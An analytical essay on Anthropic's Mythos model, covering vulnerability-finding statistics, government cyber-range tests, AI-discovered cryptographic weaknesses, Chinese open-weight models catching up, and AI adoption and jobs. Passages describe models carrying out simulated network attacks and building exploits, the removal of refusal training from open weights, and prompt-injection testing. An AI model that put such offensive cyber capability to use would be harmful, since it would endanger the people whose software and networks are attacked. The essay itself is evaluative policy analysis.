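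Glasswing only partly addressed Amodei's concern about a single company or country controlling such a tool. It spread the benefits of Mythos well beyond Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided who could use it. All eleven launch partners were American, and Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Amodei therefore objects to one country having such a model, but he seems comfortable with a group of democracies having the advantage. Anthropic also suggested in the announcement that an independent body might eventually take over the work, which would address his concern more fully.

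### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design patches quickly enough.

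Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard, which covers Mythos and other Claude models. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

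Most of the reports (3,225) went to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. The security firms confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, but those confirmed include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The gap is still widening. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the dashboard about two months earlier, when it listed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over the next two months, Claude models added 57 possible flaws for every patch. At the same patching rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports are recent and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

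Companies that owned their code and could pay people to fix it kept up with repairs much better. Mozilla repaired all 271 flaws in time for one release. Anthropic says business customers used an ordinary Claude model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, even when large companies rely on the software.

The model also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. The contractors' 89% agreement in April came from a small sample. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, looked at published cases rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers are the better judges of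 whether an attacker can reach a piece of code, though they may also be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixes. He still considers AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities. Even if only 62% of Mythos's high or critical ratings are right, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws it had rated that way by May would be correctly rated.

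### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says Mythos solved 73% of expert-level challenges, each of which tests a single skill. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025.

The institute also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must complete a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It didn't complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access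 to them, but that the tests didn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first range could be luck. The result on the second range is more informative because no model had completed it before. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the first range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

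The published comparisons with Opus 4.6 give very different impressions of how large an advance Mythos was:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for patched Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Flaws fixed in one Firefox release | 22 | 271 | Mozilla |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AI Security Institute |

The first measure would make a modest improvement look enormous if Opus 4.6 could already almost finish an exploit. The last could hide a large improvement, since later steps may be much harder than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, reaching in April the level that trend would have predicted for November. The practical gain in finding flaws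 was unclear. Mozilla's figures don't settle this, because its tools changed along with the model.

### The charge that the warning was marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier was among those who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. When Thornhill raised the same suspicion, Amodei laughed, which did little to answer it. Anthropic did stand to gain from the publicity as it prepared to sell its shares.

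Schneier's point about finding flaws is strong. Epoch AI couldn't establish a clear practical gain in that area, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws. The headline figure of thousands of vulnerabilities is therefore weaker evidence of a new ability in Mythos than it seemed.

But Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of exploits, and the evidence for that decision is better. The most dramatic figure, 181 exploits against 2, is Anthropic's own, but the institute's tests and Epoch AI's review both support a real advance in carrying out attacks. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for two months. The announcement wasn't a false alarm, although it worked well as advertising and some of its numbers were flattering.

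### Selling the same ability to everyone

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing a model like Mythos to everyone would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access that month.

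Either the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June or Anthropic settled for less than it had said was necessary, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. Such safeguards are hard to design because an attacker and a maintainer may make the same request to find flaws in a piece of software, and blocking it hinders the maintainer while allowing it helps the attacker. Anthropic's solution is to check who is asking. Since October it has offered approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer restrictions, and it is moving Glasswing's members to one of them.

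Tests with safeguards switched off show how much now depends on those safeguards. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range, a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

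Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out, so the result doesn't mean that a customer could break into one with the public version. Still, in April the best model completed a much easier range in fewer than a third of its attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

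Results on real software and hardware are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI, but neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "elite".

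### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement four days after the institute's report, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, whereas most of the flaws Mythos found were mistakes in particular programs, which a maintainer can correct. If the mathematics of an encryption method is weak, a program can follow the method perfectly and still be insecure, so everyone who uses the method may have to switch to another.

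The US standards agency NIST has already approved replacements, called *post-quantum* methods, that are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say these methods don't have the same weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The statement names no affected method, so it is hard to judge how urgent this is for everyone else. It says there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that two US government notices on 2 December had differed in tone. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems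 protecting sensitive information". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British officials, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned methods now in use. Because two companies and two governments vouch for the discovery, it is much harder to dismiss as marketing than the first claims about Mythos were.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could find them too. They consulted US officials on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. These precautions are sensible while most of the internet still uses the old cryptography. But they also leave two American companies and a few governments with knowledge that could be very powerful in an attack, which is close to the concentration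 of power Amodei warned Thornhill about. Anthropic's policy normally sets a deadline for publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw, but the joint statement doesn't set one.

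## How soon Chinese and open-weight models could match Mythos

Amodei told the Financial Times in April that Chinese developers and open-weight models could match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027. On 5 May, he said at an Anthropic event for the financial industry that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, so companies had "roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. He thought companies could end up better off than before, because there are "only so many bugs to find" and Mythos could help them write safer code.

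Amodei's range was close to the existing lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open-weight models released between January and September 2025 at 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models on security tasks. He was therefore assuming that followers would take about as long as usual to catch up, even though Mythos was an unusually large advance.

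### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

A follower can make up some of the difference by copying methods that the leader has shown to work. Academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, but Epoch AI points out that they move in both directions and that the leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

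Reaching a given level of ability also takes less compute over time. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and access to the same methods could match a given model about 15 months later. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, it could match the model in about nine months.

*Distillation* can shorten the wait further. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how much a small model can learn this way.

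Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would reduce the nine months to about four and a half. The follower would still have to work out the leader's methods and then spend perhaps three months on training.

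### What holds them back

A rival can distil a stronger model only if it can use that model. Until June, only selected organisations could use Mythos, so others couldn't easily have collected its answers. Companies also try to stop the models they sell from helping with cyberattacks, so rivals can collect fewer exploits from them than mathematical proofs. Distillation should therefore help less with hacking than with most other skills.

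Followers also have to do their own reinforcement learning, which requires suitable tasks. To train a model to break into networks, a developer needs many practice networks and a program that checks whether each attack worked. Leading companies keep such tasks private, and building them takes skilled people as well as compute.

Chips are the most important constraint. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind. Companies get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In April, Epoch AI thought the capability gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It quoted Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap might be widening.

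### What counts as a match

A Chinese model could match Mythos at different times on general tests, at finding flaws, at building exploits and at carrying out a whole attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared Mythos with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

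| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Security puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 already matched Mythos on mathematics and science tests, though both models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish them. GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos at building exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and awards credit for each step towards taking control.

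Security researchers considered GLM-5.2 as good as Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic had likewise acknowledged in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws. In this limited sense, a Chinese model caught up within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement.

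### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that DeepSeek released V4 in April and estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

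The two assessments used different tests. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on a mathematics contest, 97% to 92%, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Developers can't easily prepare a model for a private test, and CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek's estimate was therefore probably too generous about V4's general ability. The lag was smaller in security, at least on short tasks, where AISI put V4 level with a model released five months earlier.

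GLM-5.2 narrowed the security gap in June. AISI gave it 70 short tasks and found it comparable to the best models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models now trailed by 4 to 7 months, but warned that they might not reproduce the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the spring.

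Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted its release with Amodei's remark, ten weeks earlier, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested K3's security skills, and the results supported Amodei. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 built an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3's overall ExploitBench score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for those models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US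 models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than its general scores implied.

K3 came closer to Mythos on the simulated attack. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while Mythos had completed it three times in April and averaged 22. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, which means much of the gap closed in a month. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but K3 had no verified solution on the company's hardest set of challenges.

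### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A small group of partners got access first, as with Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

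noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after pretraining, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had therefore taken an existing model much closer to the American leaders in two months without a new pretraining run. That makes the shortage of chips look like less of an obstacle in security than in general ability.

Six weeks later Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that the company concluded the model had reached the level of Mythos and had weak safeguards. If so, Amodei's forecast came true before the six months were up. Anthropic has an interest in alarming people about Chinese rivals, but it gains little by telling customers that a cheap model has caught up with one of its own.

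The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is more independent. Moonshot AI announced the model on 23 October and released the weights in November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the version Anthropic released in June, and AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

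Mythos 5 is newer than the model Amodei discussed, so K3.1 Pro has very probably matched that earlier model too. The table lists a verdict for each meaning of "match".

| Meaning | Main evidence | Has a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos? |
|---|---|---|
| General test scores | GLM-5.2 level in mathematics and science in June, but far behind on PortBench | On some tests, early |
| Finding flaws | Researchers' comparisons with GLM-5.2 in June | In some scenarios, early |
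| Building exploits | Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 in September | Probably, but the claim comes from a competitor |
| Completing a simulated attack | AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro | Yes, in October or November |

K3.1 Pro has probably closed much of the remaining gap in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth among 215 comparable models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on the same index. But the experience with DeepSeek V4 is a reason to wait for private tests.

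Amodei's forecast has therefore come true, at the early end of his range. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro six months and six days after the interview appeared. Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models, so they could have caught up before then.

Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, so developers who were 4 to 7 months behind that trend should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. K3.1 Pro took less than seven months, although the simulated attacks on which it matched Mythos 5 don't directly test exploit-building. AISI thinks the gap with the leading closed models has "broadly held" because those models have also improved.

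The repairs are well behind Amodei's deadline. By 2 November, just before Moonshot was due to release the weights, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. An attacker using K3.1 Pro wouldn't necessarily find the same flaws, but would need only a few.

### Why a release can't be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't see how people use those copies, improve the safeguards when someone gets past them, or take the copies back. Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these cover only the copies run by Z.ai or by customers who choose to use them.

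Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training remains in the published weights. But people with the weights can often remove it easily, and they may not need to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that didn't mention a criminal purpose.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less capable of attacks in the first place. In principle this is a better safeguard, because it leaves no hidden ability to unlock, but the model still performed as well as Mythos 5. Either Moonshot removed little, or the model would otherwise have been even more capable.

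The cost of running open-weight models offers limited protection against misuse. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, so even at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But a criminal group could rent machines with enough memory, and smaller open-weight models are very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4.

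### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight models have large benefits. A hospital or bank can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study the model's internals, which some safety research requires. Companies can also save a lot of money. In June, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 and $50 from Claude Fable 5.

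The US government strengthened the case that month when it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days later and told customers that powerful AI shouldn't be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Gordon quotes analysts who expected governments and companies outside the United States to look for models that Washington couldn't switch off.

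After Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing restrictions, and Google and OpenAI later joined. Anthropic didn't sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

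Amodei replied in a statement on the Anthropic website on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He said it also wouldn't address his main fear, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and keep them for its army and secret police.

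He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that tests might show that some open-weight models are safe, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that could make such models safer.

Sacks's charge is weaker than it looks, because Amodei rejected the policy that would have helped Anthropic most directly. But chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei's motives don't determine whether these measures would work. The record since April suggests that chip controls can slow Chinese developers but won't stop them for long from getting an ability like Mythos's.

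The letter's signatories also argued that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, particularly in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. In computer security, both sides have some evidence. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models tried to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the site used open-weight models to help fend them off. But Hugging Face has skilled staff, while many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't keep up with the flaws they already know about.

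### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese models were quickly gaining customers in the United States by June, and Microsoft was among the companies considering adding them to its platforms, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Price is a large part of the attraction. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

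A ban on such use wouldn't stop attackers, but a narrower rule might protect the companies themselves, for example by keeping Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure.

One risk for such companies is that a model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or document. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. These tests can't rule out a weakness that a developer planted deliberately. That possibility is a stronger reason to keep the models out of power stations than out of food-delivery apps. American open-weight models would reduce the dependence on Chinese suppliers, but their developers couldn't recall them either.

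## Jobs and the claim that AI spreads "at the speed of trust"

A model like Mythos changes the economy only when people use it, however quickly rivals match it. Amodei told the Financial Times that AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust". *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use, and it can lag far behind what the technology is able to do. A model may improve enormously in a year, but a hospital or an insurer will hand work over to it only as staff come to trust it. Amodei thought unkept promises slowed this down. The Decoder quotes him imagining the public's reaction to talk of AI's benefits: "Is that just propaganda?" He answered that the industry had to produce those benefits.

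Amodei had given a fuller account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February. He described fast exponential growth in what models can do, followed by a second exponential in their adoption. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow his "country of geniuses" by a year or two, or possibly by as many as five.

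### The S-curve of adoption

Economists often describe diffusion with an S-curve. Few people use a new technology at first, so few others see it working. Adoption speeds up as users multiply, then slows again because hardly anyone is left to persuade. The logistic formula gives a simple version:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, t₀ is the time at which half of them have, and r is the growth rate. The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning users divided by non-users, because the odds grow by a factor of e^r every year. At 10% use the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 years if r is 1 per year and about 8.8 years if r is 0.5.

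| Years after reaching 10% | Use at a growth rate of 1 | Use at a growth rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% |
| 4 | 86% | 45% |
| 6 | 98% | 69% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 86% |

Distrust could slow the adoption of AI or permanently limit it, and Amodei's phrase "at the speed of trust" covers only the first possibility. Halving the growth rate would only postpone widespread use, but if three in ten firms never use AI, adoption would level off at 70%.

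### Whether trust is what holds AI back

Trust in AI is low in the United States, and by some measures it is falling. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites three recent polls. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up sharply in a year. It also found that trust in how businesses use AI had dropped after two years of gains. Pew found that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

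Yet use kept climbing, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which shouldn't have happened if public trust set the pace. But the polls are a poor test of the claim because they measure opinions of AI in general. Someone can distrust the industry and still let a chatbot draft emails, since a bad draft is easy to spot.

Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, conducted between late February and early April. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, and the share rose from 64% of the smallest to 83% of those with at least 1,000 staff. Only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. A lack of uses for the technology stood out as an obstacle, with 38% naming it as the main one. Genre and Parpais conclude that the challenge now lies less in adopting AI than in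 using it to improve how a firm works.

Some evidence does suggest that trust affects adoption. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found markedly lower adoption in France, which differences in firm size and industry did not explain. French firms were less likely than others to blame a shortage of skills and more likely to mention worries about data, privacy and ethics, as Amodei's claim would predict. But some firms that decided against AI for other reasons, such as cost, may also cite privacy because it sounds more respectable to a central bank.

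Amodei's own examples on the podcast were mostly about procedure. A large company has to put a tool like Claude Code through legal, security and compliance reviews, then work out how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. It also has to rewrite old software and change permissions. Part of this depends on trust, since a security review is how a company decides whether to trust a supplier. But reorganising the work would take time even if everyone trusted the model completely.

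Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, although a new employee is much riskier than another copy of a model they have already tested, and takes far longer to read the files. He still pays people for simple text jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, because models do them at about seven out of ten and don't improve with feedback. Amodei conceded part of this, saying that models' unreliability at operating a computer was one of the things blocking their use.

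In a March 2026 study, Anthropic measured how far the use of AI at work lags behind what it can do. It started with the tasks that make up about 800 American occupations and an earlier rating of whether a language model could make each task at least twice as fast. It then checked which tasks appeared in work-related use of Claude, giving full weight to those that people had automated and half weight to those where Claude only assisted. In computing and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic attributed such gaps to the limits of models, legal constraints, and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result. For example, a model could help authorise repeat prescriptions, but Anthropic hadn't seen Claude doing it. The real gap is smaller, because these figures leave out the use of competitors' models.

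The occupation with the highest coverage was computer programming, at 75%. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so they don't have to trust the model. That suggests reliability and ease of checking matter more than trust in the ordinary sense. People also sometimes trust AI too much and use it even when it slows them down. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done.

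"The speed of trust" is therefore a partial explanation at best. It fits medicine or law, where a mistake is serious and someone is liable for it. The more basic difficulty for most firms in the French survey seems to be that they have the tool but haven't found much use for it.

### The "crisis of trust" post

Amodei returned to the subject in a long post on X on 15 August. According to Fortune (2026), he was responding in part to criticism that his own warnings had turned the public against AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him as saying that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In an extract on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Amodei added that he thought the causes of this suspicion went back decades and that AI was only the latest case (Willison, 2026).

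Amodei didn't think advertising would help, because people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché or a deception. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. He mentioned "early glimmers" in biology and medicine but gave no results.

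Gioino disagrees about the warnings. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising because it makes people think of crashes, and she argues that Anthropic makes the same mistake whenever it presents itself as the safe AI company. The comparison partly supports Amodei, since passengers board aeroplanes because they rarely crash, largely thanks to strict rules. Trust fell in the polls while Amodei was issuing the warnings, but plenty else was happening to AI in those months, so we can't tell from the polls who is right.

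### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei gave his most famous warning, telling Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* noted that he cited no research for the figure. He repeated it in his January 2026 essay and at Davos, and it came up again in the April interview.

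The forecast already includes a guess about how fast AI will spread. Amodei expected AI as capable as people within two years, and Fortune reports that he put the loss at only 50% because such AI would take a while to spread. In the logistic example, going from 10% to 50% takes 2.2 years at the faster rate and 4.4 at the slower one, so the forecast could still hold if AI spread half as fast. But "use" would then have to mean that AI replaces the worker, which is a much stricter definition than the French survey's.

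The prediction is also hard to prove wrong. Each time Amodei repeats "one to five years", the deadline moves later. It was May 2030 in the first version and January 2031 in the essay. He also hasn't said which jobs count as entry-level, or whether a job that a company never advertises counts as eliminated.

Amodei changed his emphasis on 5 May 2026, at the financial industry event where he also discussed how long companies had to repair their software. Drawing on the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saw this as a change in his message. He might have changed his mind, Lichtenberg suggested, or pessimism might have become bad for a company that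 was suing the Pentagon and facing regulation. By August, Ma described Amodei as presenting AI as a way to multiply output, and noted that Sam Altman had also softened his message as both companies prepared to go public.

But Amodei didn't withdraw the forecast. He said almost in the same breath that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining an economy more than usual can produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption".

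### The Jevons argument

William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Steam power got cheaper, and people found enough new uses for it to outweigh the coal saved. By the same argument, if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the country may need more lawyers than before.

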